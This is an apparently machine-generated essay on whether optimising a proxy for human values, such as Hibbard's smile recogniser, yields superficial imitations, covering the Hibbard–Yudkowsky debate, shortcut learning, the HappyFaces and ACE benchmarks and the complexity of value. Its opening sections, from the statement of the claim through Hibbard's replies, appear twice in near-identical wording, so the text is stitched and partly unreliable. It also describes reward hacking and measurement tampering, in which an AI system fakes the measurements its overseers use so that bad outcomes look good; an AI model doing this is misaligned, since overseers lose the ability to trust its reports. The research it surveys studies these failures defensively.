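# Does optimising a proxy for human values yield superficial imitations, and do generative models show the same gap?

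## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

The claim is that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a simple sign of something people value will produce things that have the sign but lack what people valued. The smiling-faces thought experiment illustrates this. A smile is a visible sign of happiness, and a machine can learn to recognise smiles from labelled photographs. Suppose engineers then build a far more powerful machine whose only aim is to get high scores from that recogniser. Pleasing people may be the machine's only way to produce smiles while it is weak, but once it is strong it has easier ways, and it might cover everything within reach with tiny smiling faces that belong to nobody. The argument is older than the programs that now produce convincing pictures and prose on request, and those programs offer a way to test it.

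### Hibbard's proposal

The case began as an attack on a real proposal, which Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard asked how people could live safely with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He rejected binding such machines by rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer might. He wanted to give the machines good motives instead.

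He proposed that engineers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever behaviour led to it and unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and measures such as health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

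Hibbard's proposal was broader than "reward smiles". He himself warned against reducing a machine's values to one number such as average human happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. His model was a mother's love for her children, which attends to each child and goes where it is needed.

### The objection and the replies

In June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it he quoted Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure (Yudkowsky, 2008). He asked whether a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal connections to fit examples) that had learned to recognise smiling human faces would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as one. If so, a superintelligence that took its values from the network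 might tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", because pictures that small would yield the most smiles from a given amount of matter. He also told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days and the others sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

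Hibbard (2006) made three complaints about Yudkowsky's chapter in *Re: Two draft papers*, posted to a public mailing list on 5 June. First, he said he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. Second, he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, which tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool, so Yudkowsky should not have assumed "such a poor implementation". Third, he said the chapter attacked an idea he had since replaced.

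The last complaint was right about the dates, since Hibbard had published his revision in 2004, two years before the criticism. The revision replaces the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes that run side by side. The first set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises as humans. The second set learns how to behave, and is reinforced by happiness as the first set currently defines it. People can therefore keep correcting the definition as the world changes.

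Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He had told the tank story to illustrate a general problem with supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled), and Hibbard had not presented an algorithm that avoided it. Yudkowsky's main argument was that correction would come too late. A young AI cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, so nobody has occasion to tell it that they do not count. Once it can make them, a few programmers' frowns will count for very little against an astronomical number of smiles. He also thought Hibbard was using "stupid" to mean "far from what I wanted", which does not measure how capable a machine is.

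Hibbard (2006) replied on 7 June, asking whether the charge was that reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, cannot produce intelligence, or that it produces intelligence which is unfriendly to people. The tank story showed a failure of the first kind, and the smiley faces seemed to him to require a machine that was brilliant at everything except recognising humans. He now repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the idea. In that version, the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how. It counts death as maximal unhappiness, so it never gains by killing unhappy people, and it gains nothing by changing the number of people. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and it models what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect one another.

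Yudkowsky dismissed most of this as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which was hasty, because several of the conditions block perverse outcomes that a cruder design would risk. But the condition about accurate recognition assumes what is in dispute. Yudkowsky (2006) made his case on this point most clearly in his second reply, on 12 June. He wrote that telling two things apart is easy, since any program can find that a photograph of a smiling woman and a drawing of a smiley face are different strings of ones and zeros. Classifying them is harder, because nothing in a picture specifies which group it belongs to. He imagined an AI that has learned from three smiles, labelled "plus", and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled "minus". It is later given galaxies, nanofactories, smiley faces and more human smiles. A rule that puts only the human smiles in "plus" and a rule that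 also includes the smiley faces both fit every label it received. The tank story also works in reverse, since someone who wanted a weather detector but got a tank detector from the same photographs would have thought that network was the stupid one.

He made a similar argument against the 2004 revision. If human agreement defines happiness, the machine needs something that counts as agreement, and tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count. This is worrying because the revised design is circular. The machine uses its own recogniser to identify humans, then takes the agreement of those it has identified as confirmation of its judgement. If it wrongly identified something as human early on, that thing's agreement could reinforce the mistake.

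Hibbard (2006) gave his fullest defence on 15 June. People constantly rely on shared categories, and they share them well enough to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn those categories too if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. He granted that people disagree about borderline cases, but a molecular smiley face is not one of them, because people nearly all agree on what a human is. In a public summary, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face, and that those assumptions contradict each other.

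I do not think the contradiction is there, at least for the 2001 design.

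## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

The claim is that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a simple sign of something people value will produce things that have the sign but lack what people valued. The smiling-faces thought experiment illustrates this. A smile is a visible sign of happiness, and a machine can learn to recognise smiles from labelled photographs. Suppose engineers then build a far more powerful machine whose only aim is to make that recogniser give high scores. While the machine is weak, pleasing people may be its only way to produce smiles. Once it is strong, it has easier ways, and it might cover everything within reach with tiny smiling faces that belong to nobody. The argument predates the programs that now produce convincing pictures and prose on request, and those programs offer a way to test it.

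### Hibbard's proposal

The claim began as an attack on a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely with machines much more intelligent than themselves. He wanted to give the machines good motives. He rejected binding them by rules, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he did not want a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes.

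In his plan, engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever behaviour led to it and unhappiness discourages it. The complex machines could learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

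Hibbard's proposal was broader than "reward smiles". He warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that might reward killing unhappy people. He based the machine's values on a mother's love for her children, which values each child and goes where it is needed.

### The objection and the replies

In June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, he used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure (Yudkowsky, 2008). He asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling human faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as one, and whether a superintelligence that took its values from that network would then tile the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". A machine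 that could build at the molecular scale would get the most smiles out of a given amount of matter by making them that small. He also told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal connections to fit examples) that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to be taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

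In *Re: Two draft papers*, posted to a public mailing list on 5 June, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints. He said that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people, which tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool, and that Yudkowsky should not have assumed "such a poor implementation". He also said that the chapter attacked an idea he had since replaced.

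The last complaint was accurate about the dates, since Hibbard had published his revision in 2004, two years before the criticism. The revision replaces the fixed recogniser with two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises as humans. The other learns how to behave, reinforced by happiness as the first set currently defines it. People can therefore keep correcting the definition as the world changes.

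Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that he saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted named opponents and Hibbard had put the idea in print. He argued that the tank story illustrated a problem with supervised learning in general (learning from examples that people have labelled), and that Hibbard had not presented an algorithm that avoided it. His main argument was that correction would come too late. A young AI cannot fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, so nobody has reason to tell it that they do not count. By the time it can make them, an astronomical number of smiles far outweighs a few programmers' frowns. He also thought that Hibbard was using "stupid" to mean "far from what I wanted", which does not measure a machine's capability.

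Hibbard (2006) replied on 7 June, asking whether the charge was that reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, cannot produce intelligence, or that it produces intelligence which is unfriendly to people. He thought the tank story showed a failure of intelligence, while the smiley faces seemed to require a machine that was highly intelligent except in the part that recognises humans. He no longer supported hard-wired recognition, and he asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the idea, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning how. It counts death as maximal unhappiness, so it never gains by killing unhappy people, and it gains nothing by merely changing the number of people. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It also models what makes each person happy in the long run and how people affect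 one another.

Yudkowsky was hasty in dismissing this list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", because several of the conditions block perverse outcomes that a cruder design would risk. But the condition about accurate recognition assumes what is in dispute. Yudkowsky (2006) made his case most clearly on this point, in his second reply, on 12 June. He wrote that any program can easily tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a drawing of a smiley face, because they are different strings of ones and zeros. Classifying them is harder, he argued, because a picture contains no label for the group it belongs to.

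He imagined an AI that has learned from three smiles, labelled "plus", and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled "minus". It later encounters galaxies, nanofactories, smiley faces and more human smiles. A rule that puts only the human smiles in "plus" fits every label it received, and so does a rule that also includes the smiley faces. The tank story also works in reverse, because somebody who wanted a weather detector but got a tank detector from the same photographs would have thought that network was stupid.

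His answer to the 2004 revision made a similar argument. If human agreement defines happiness, the machine needs something that counts as agreement, and tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count. The revised design gives reason to worry about this, because the machine's own recogniser decides who is human, and the agreement of those it has recognised then confirms its judgement. If it made an early mistake about who counts as human, those it wrongly recognised could confirm the mistake.

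Hibbard (2006) gave his fullest defence on 15 June. He argued that people constantly rely on shared categories and understand each other well enough, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn those categories too if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. He granted that people disagree about borderline cases, but a molecular smiley face is not one of them, because people are nearly unanimous about what a human is. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public summary, Hibbard (2006) put the complaint more sharply. He said Yudkowsky's assumptions contradict each other, because they make the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

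The contradiction is less clear than it looks, at least for the 2001 design. There the recogniser comes first, from relatively simple machines, and stays fixed while a far more capable machine works to satisfy it. In the same summary, Hibbard himself described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. If they are separate, a more capable means guarantees nothing about the motives. His argument from consensus is harder to dismiss. People do acquire shared categories from limited experience, so it is possible for a learner to do this, and Yudkowsky had shown only that the wrong rule fits the examples, not that a learner would be likely to pick it. Still, a reward for agreement might teach a machine to agree with people or to obtain signs of agreement, and Hibbard assumes the first.

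Five years later, Yudkowsky (2011) restated the point as a general thesis in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. He observed that people who first hear of the problem of making a superintelligence turn out well often propose a simple design as the solution. He thought the problem was solvable, though not simply, and recommended detailed learning of human values as the basis for further refinement. The longer version of the paper gives the smiley machine a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) of "smiles", which is narrower than anything Hibbard had proposed. Readers have since disputed whether Yudkowsky was predicting a machine that fails to learn what people meant or one that learns it but does not pursue it.

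### The terms

Both men leaned on ordinary words, "recognise" above all, and meant different things by them. Later research has a more exact vocabulary.

A *proxy* is something measurable that somebody scores or rewards in place of what people want. For example, a school that wants its pupils to understand history counts exam marks. The *intended thing* is what the people who chose the proxy wanted, as they would judge it when well informed. A traveller who books the hotel with the best photographs wants a clean, quiet room, and learns on arrival whether she got one. A *superficial instance* satisfies the proxy, but people would not count it as the intended thing, such as wax fruit that looks real but can't be eaten.

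*Optimisation pressure* is how far a search or training process moves from ordinary cases towards cases with extreme scores. A shopper applies a little by choosing the better-reviewed of two kettles, and much more by buying the top-rated of ten thousand, which may have the highest rating only because the seller's relatives reviewed it. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. For example, if a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, they will hang up on difficult customers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a machine gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend and would reject.

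Three kinds of learned system matter for the tests. A *classifier* scores how well an input fits a category, as a spam filter does with email. A *generator* produces images, video or text, usually by imitating human examples; the phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a small one. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer, and its scores are then used to train another system, which doesn't learn from those people directly. Hibbard's 2001 recogniser is a classifier used as a reward model is, to provide the training signal for another system.

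How an output is chosen also matters. *Sampling* draws an output at random, in proportion to its probability under the model. *Maximising* searches for the output with the highest score, however unusual it is.

### Four claims in one

The smiling-faces argument packs together several claims that call for different evidence.

1. Examples underdetermine the concept. Any limited set of labelled cases fits many rules, far more than anyone could list, and the rules disagree about cases that nobody has labelled. The test is whether learners that agree on familiar cases part ways on unfamiliar ones, and whether they part from people.
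2. The concept depends on many values. A person who says that a molecular smiley face does not count may be drawing on much more than a notion of what smiles look like. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, puts the thesis in terms of a list of valued things by the philosopher William Frankena, which it holds would not fit into one page of Python code. The entry concedes that nobody can establish this definitely without first settling what makes something valuable.
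3. Strong optimisation finds the difference. A recogniser can be wrong about objects that never turn up and do no harm. The danger needs a search that reaches those objects and prefers them, which researchers can look for by pushing a score upwards and asking people what they think of the results.
4. Today's models show this. Here it is easy to run three questions together: whether a model can produce good examples, whether its judgement holds up when something maximises it, and whether it acts on what it knows people meant.

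The first claim is close to a truth of logic, but it does not imply that any actual learner will choose a bad rule. A program that draws convincing smiling people does not refute the third claim, because drawing a likely picture barely tests a definition of a smile. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus, if it is right, removes most of the practical concern raised by the first claim. It leaves open how well a recogniser that agrees with people on every case they have seen would hold up under a search through cases they have not seen.

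## Can examples alone teach a machine what was meant?

People who teach a machine by example give it their labels but not their reasons. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) based his fullest argument against Hibbard's smile recogniser on this omission. He returned to his 2006 example, in which every label the AI has seen fits both a rule that excludes molecular smiley faces and a rule that includes them.

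Yudkowsky then asked which rule the AI will choose, and which rule is correct. The AI's choice depends on how it generalises, while the correct rule depends on what the people who labelled the pictures wanted. The pictures alone don't determine either answer. A person might have marked the smiles positive because of the shape of the mouth, or because the smile belonged to a happy human. If the set contains no molecular smiley faces, both reasons lead to the same labels.

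### Counting the rules

The labels leave a lot open even when the pictures are very small. A three-by-three grid of squares, each black or white, has 2^9, or 512, possible pictures. A yes-or-no concept is a list of verdicts, one for each picture, so there are 2^512 possible concepts.

Suppose somebody labels 100 different pictures. The other 412 could each be labelled either way, so 2^412 concepts, a number with 125 digits, still fit her labels. For any picture she has not labelled, exactly half of these concepts (2^411) include it, because each concept that includes it can be paired with one that excludes it and is otherwise identical. Labelling more pictures leaves the split even for any picture still unlabelled. Even after she has labelled 511 pictures, two concepts remain, and they differ on the last picture.

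Yudkowsky gave figures for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65536) possible concepts. A learner with no preference among the concepts would need a label for every image.

Any learner that does better must therefore prefer some concepts to others before it sees the examples. Researchers call that preference its *inductive bias*. In the three-by-three case, suppose a learner considers only rules of the form "yes if at least so many squares are black". There are eleven such rules, from "at least none" to "at least ten". If a picture with four black squares gets a no and one with five gets a yes, only "at least five" fits, and the learner can classify all 512 pictures after seeing two. But that rule may be wrong, because the person may have meant pictures that contain a vertical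 line, and only the second picture happened to contain one.

The count shows that something other than the examples must choose the rule, but it doesn't show that real networks choose badly. It gives equal weight to every concept, and nearly all of those concepts are arbitrary lists that no person or network would arrive at. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) states more exactly when training can go wrong. Suppose an unintended rule fits the training data as well as the intended one but fails on new data. If the learner's bias does not match the intended rule, ordinary training may land closer to the unintended one. Experiments are needed to tell whether that happens to real networks.

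### The tank detector

For many years people answered that question with the story of a network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather. In the version in *Magical Categories*, researchers trained the network on half of their 200 photographs. It then classified the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. Holding back half of the photographs was sensible, but it could not expose the mistake because weather and tanks were linked in the same way in both halves. Yudkowsky concluded that past success guarantees future success only when the new cases come from the same process as the old ones.

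The story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of tellings and found that they differ on almost everything. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the giveaway is clouds, shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The earliest printed version Branwen found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book the same year without calling it a legend.

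The tank story probably began as a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. He told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anybody had checked. Branwen suspects that the talk described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which Kanal later remembered as a success that the US Army classified. An earlier report from their project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so if Branwen has the right project, its researchers had already guarded against the problem Fredkin raised.

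Branwen thinks that the story exaggerates a real problem. He argues that a modern image network would be unlikely to rely on brightness, because engineers standardise brightness and train on lightened and darkened copies of each picture. They also usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs, and they can map which parts of an image influence the network's output. These defences work well against this mistake, but less well against a cue that nobody has thought to remove. A map of influential regions also can't show whether a network that relies on the mouth region is responding to happiness or to a curve.

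### Shortcuts in real networks

*Shortcut learning* is the documented counterpart of the tank story. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under harder conditions. For example, an image network may classify objects by surface texture, whereas people would use shape.

Some of the popular examples need as much care as the tank story. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. The classifier was real, but Branwen points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people could spot the fault. He reports a better case from 2019, in which an older kind of image classifier identified horses by the copyright watermark on their photographs. A deep network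 trained on the same collection used the horses themselves, though it may have used the sky to identify aeroplanes.

Relying on such cues can lower accuracy on new pictures. Branwen cites a 2011 study in which a recogniser trained on cars from one collection of photographs fell from 57 to 36 per cent accuracy on cars from another. He takes an optimistic view of this, since the recogniser had learned a good deal that carried over. But accuracy on some kinds of picture can be worse than the average suggests. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and in its training pictures the background usually matches the bird. Daniels and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network identified the type of bird correctly in 84.7 per cent of test pictures. On the worst combination of bird and background, its accuracy was 51.1 per cent, which is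 close to chance.

Better models do not necessarily remove the problem. Models that score higher on familiar data usually score higher on unfamiliar data too, and researchers have often taken this to mean that harmful cues are rare in practice. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces much of this pattern to averaging over very different test cases, and its method finds coherent groups of cases where the pattern does not hold. The molecular smiley faces in the smiling-faces argument would also be a rare group, so a good average score would not show how a model classifies them.

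### Smiling faces marked "SAD"

Aligned AI, a company whose researchers include Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, built a test that closely resembles Hibbard's recogniser. Its HappyFaces benchmark consists of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face carries the word "HAPPY" and every other face the word "SAD". A network could therefore get a perfect training score by recognising smiles or by reading the words. The correct label for a smiling face marked "SAD" is undetermined until somebody explains what the labels were for. The company expected an ordinary network to use the word, which is more prominent than the expression.

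In the benchmark, an algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, instead of guessing which was meant. It also receives a second, unlabelled set of pictures, in which some faces conflict with their words. In principle, a person can then choose between the classifiers by answering one question about a conflicting picture.

The difficulty depends on how many of the unlabelled pictures conflict, a share known as the *mix rate*. Aligned AI compared its own methods with DivDis, an algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) that trains several classifiers to differ on unlabelled data. DivDis works best when about half of the pictures conflict. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, Aligned AI's best result was 92.5 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two tasks. Its average across mix rates from zero to 30 per cent was about 90 per cent. The baseline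 is 75 per cent, because two classifiers that both read the word would score 100 per cent on words and 50 per cent on expressions.

The company that designed the test produced those first results, using a method it had not yet published. Daniels and colleagues, a group that includes Armstrong and Gorman, later described a method of this kind, called ACE, and tested it on other collections. ACE trains two classifiers together, requiring both to fit all the labelled examples. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most and trains each classifier to be more confident in its own answer on those examples. This can turn a small accidental difference between the classifiers into two distinct rules.

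ACE needs an estimate of how often the two cues conflict in the new data. Across six collections of images and text, a version set for a rate of at least 10 per cent did best when the true rate was 10 per cent, and got worse as the rate rose. A version set for at least 50 per cent did best from 50 per cent upwards and poorly below that. On Waterbirds, the second version raised accuracy on the worst combination from 51.1 to 70.9 per cent, but the network still got nearly three in ten of those pictures wrong.

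Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on *measurement tampering*, a problem in which the proxy differs from the intended goal. An AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge its work, so that a bad outcome looks good. The learner is given trusted cases, in which the measurements are always accurate, and must then tell real successes from faked ones. On one of two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method. On the other, it beat the simpler methods but not the best one. The language models had about 350 million and one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the result is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

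These experiments show that a learner can keep two readings of its labels open, which answers part of Yudkowsky's argument. But the experimenters made the task easier by choosing collections with two clear human concepts in them and by using the correct test labels to decide which classifier stood for which concept. The method also needs examples on which the two readings disagree. For Hibbard's recogniser, those would be pictures of molecular smiley faces, supplied before any machine could make them. Anyone can draw such faces and add them to the training set now that Yudkowsky has described them, but this isn't possible for cases nobody has imagined.

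### Would an intelligent machine find the right concept anyway?

In 2008, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised this possibility in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal, but he thought the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions was a key to intelligence, perhaps the key. He argued that a machine with this ability would not confuse a tiny smiley face with a happy person.

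Yudkowsky answered, as he had answered Hibbard, that the difficulty is in classifying things, not in telling them apart. A molecular smiley face and the smile of somebody with half their face burned off are both unusual cases, but people would want to count only the second as a smile. He added that one object falls under many deep abstractions. An apple, for example, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource.

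He also argued that Legg's point could count against Hibbard's plan. A machine that is rewarded for smiling faces and clearly understands that they differ from happiness will go on pursuing smiling faces. *Magical Categories* makes the same point with a machine that classifies every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. Once powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would therefore rule out the molecular smiley faces, but the engineers' target would still be wrong.

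John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, later gave a more precise version of the idea that capable learners will share people's concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* starts from the fact that most details of a physical system make little difference to anything far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a balloon hardly matter to a person across the room, while the temperature and pressure of the gas summarise most of what does. Wentworth's hypothesis is that many different learners will discover the same summaries, and that these are roughly the concepts people already use. If so, learners would not seriously consider most of the 2^412 concepts in the small example.

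There is some evidence for this. Daniels and colleagues relied on the hypothesis when they designed ACE, which encourages each classifier to draw its boundary where examples are sparse, on the assumption that human concepts have their boundaries there too. The classifiers often recovered concepts that people would recognise, such as the bird and its background. The paper also cites the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. This support is weaker than it may seem, because the networks may be similar partly because they all learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote.

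Other results from the same experiments count against a strong version of the hypothesis, because they indicate that a network can do well in training without learning any concept a person would name. When neither cue is much easier to learn than the other, an ordinary network tends to draw a boundary that cuts across both concepts and matches neither. Daniels and colleagues also warn that their classifiers can learn to disagree about unrelated features while still fitting every label.

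The smiling-faces problem could remain even if the hypothesis is true. Both cues in HappyFaces are natural concepts, since people readily recognise expressions and read words. The shape of a smile is also a natural concept, and probably a simpler one than the happiness of a living person. A machine might share all of these concepts with us and still attach the label "smile" to one its teachers did not mean. But if the hypothesis is true, correcting the machine could take far fewer labels. A few well-chosen conflicting cases could be enough to pick one concept from a short list, whereas the bare count requires a label for every picture.

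## Why do human judgements of the real thing draw on many values?

Most people would immediately reject a molecular smiley face but struggle to say what rule they had applied. According to the complexity-of-value thesis, this is because people want smiles for the sake of many other things they care about, including who is smiling and why, and they draw on all of these when they judge a strange new object. Yudkowsky argued for the thesis in essays from 2007 onwards. Philosophers had been debating a closely related claim since the early 1980s, and psychologists have tested part of the thesis by asking people who counts as happy.

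### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome occurs. It has no mind and does not understand English. The user can also favour some outcomes over others by setting how likely a reset is after each one. In effect, the device multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by its chance of avoiding a reset. If it resets time after 99 per cent of heads and 1 per cent of tails, a fair coin will land tails with odds of 99 to 1.

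In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building and his mother is inside. He holds up a photograph so the device can identify her, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose that firefighters are ordinarily a hundred times more likely to carry her thirty metres away than an explosion is to throw her a hundred metres, and that every ten metres makes a future ten times more likely to survive the resets. The explosion takes her seventy metres further, so that future is ten million times more likely to survive than the rescue. Since it started out a hundred times less likely, it ends up 100,000 times more likely.

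The user could forbid explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition covers only one of his many judgements. He would prefer that she come out unburned and not terrified. He would give up the family dog to save her, but reluctantly. He might have to think for some time about whether he would accept a convicted murderer's death in exchange for her life, and whether it would matter if the murderer died trying to save her. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", though he exempted genies too weak or unintelligent to do much. A human rescuer can safely act on a short request because the rescuer shares most of the judgements behind it and would not think of blowing up the building.

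The story shows only that distance is a poor proxy for rescue and that the obvious repairs fail. It leaves open whether every repair short of a whole morality would fail. A wish that she be unhurt and beside him in ten minutes, with nobody else harmed, would exclude most of the horrible outcomes. But "unhurt" and "harmed" contain many judgements, which would also have to be spelled out for the device.

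### How long is the description?

*Complexity of value* states the thesis as a claim about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Here the output would be a person's judgement of every possible outcome.

The rule "yes if at least five squares are black" gives a verdict on each of the 512 three-by-three grids in a few words, but most of the 2^512 possible lists of verdicts can't be summarised so briefly. There are fewer than 2^502 programs shorter than 502 binary digits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be generated by a program at least eleven digits shorter than the list itself.

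Human values must have some pattern, since people predict one another's verdicts fairly well. Yudkowsky accepted that a finite brain has a finite description and denied only that the description is short. In a note added in 2024, he identified this denial as his essay's main point. *Complexity of value* includes Frankena's list of values, which ranges from life and health to beauty and the just distribution of goods. The list is short only because readers already know what the words mean.

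That dependence on known words is a problem for the thesis. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and in a language with one symbol for "whatever Anna would approve of", Anna's values take one symbol. Mathematicians usually set this problem aside because changing languages adds at most a fixed amount to the length of any description, but here that amount could be as large as a full description of human morality. The thesis therefore has to specify a language without evaluative words, such as one that describes only positions and distances. Nobody has measured how long a description of human values would be in such a language.

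### Boredom and fragility

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) adds the claim that losing a single part of human value could destroy nearly all the worth of the result. *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach somebody 90 per cent like your friend. Fragility does not follow from complexity, since a novel is much longer than a telephone number but survives a misprint.

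Boredom is his leading example. He imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks the dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind would do this if it scored each moment separately and added up the scores, because filling every moment with the highest-scoring experience gives the highest total. For a person, the worth of a moment depends partly on what came before it.

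Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but does not care whether the discoveries and relationships are real. It spends its existence feeling that it has made an important discovery when it has not. In the reverse case, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He admitted that he did not know whether such a mind is possible.

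He argued that wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans. The usefulness of exploring would not lead every intelligent being to dislike repetition, he said, because for most goals exploring helps only up to a point, after which the best course is to keep repeating the best option found so far.

The example may exaggerate the damage, because human values overlap. People can't learn the same thing again unless they forget it first, and two people who relive the same afternoon forever lack much of what makes a friendship. A mind that kept curiosity and friendship in their full human form would therefore have reasons to vary its life even if it never felt bored. Yudkowsky claimed only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless. How many such values there are is unsettled, and the researcher Katja Grace doubts that value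 is so fragile.

### Can people say what they value?

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) collected evidence that people often do not know what they value. If human values were simple, people might be expected to know them. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked why he had chosen it. Very few noticed the switch, and the others readily explained their choice. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had originally picked looked solemn.

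Muehlhauser and Helm also described a patient whose brain hemispheres were disconnected. When his right hemisphere saw the command "walk", he got up and left. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the command.

They also cited studies in which a faint bad smell, or feeling clean, changed people's moral judgements, but this evidence has since weakened. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on this kind of disgust and found a very small average effect, which disappeared when they allowed for unpublished studies that had found no effect.

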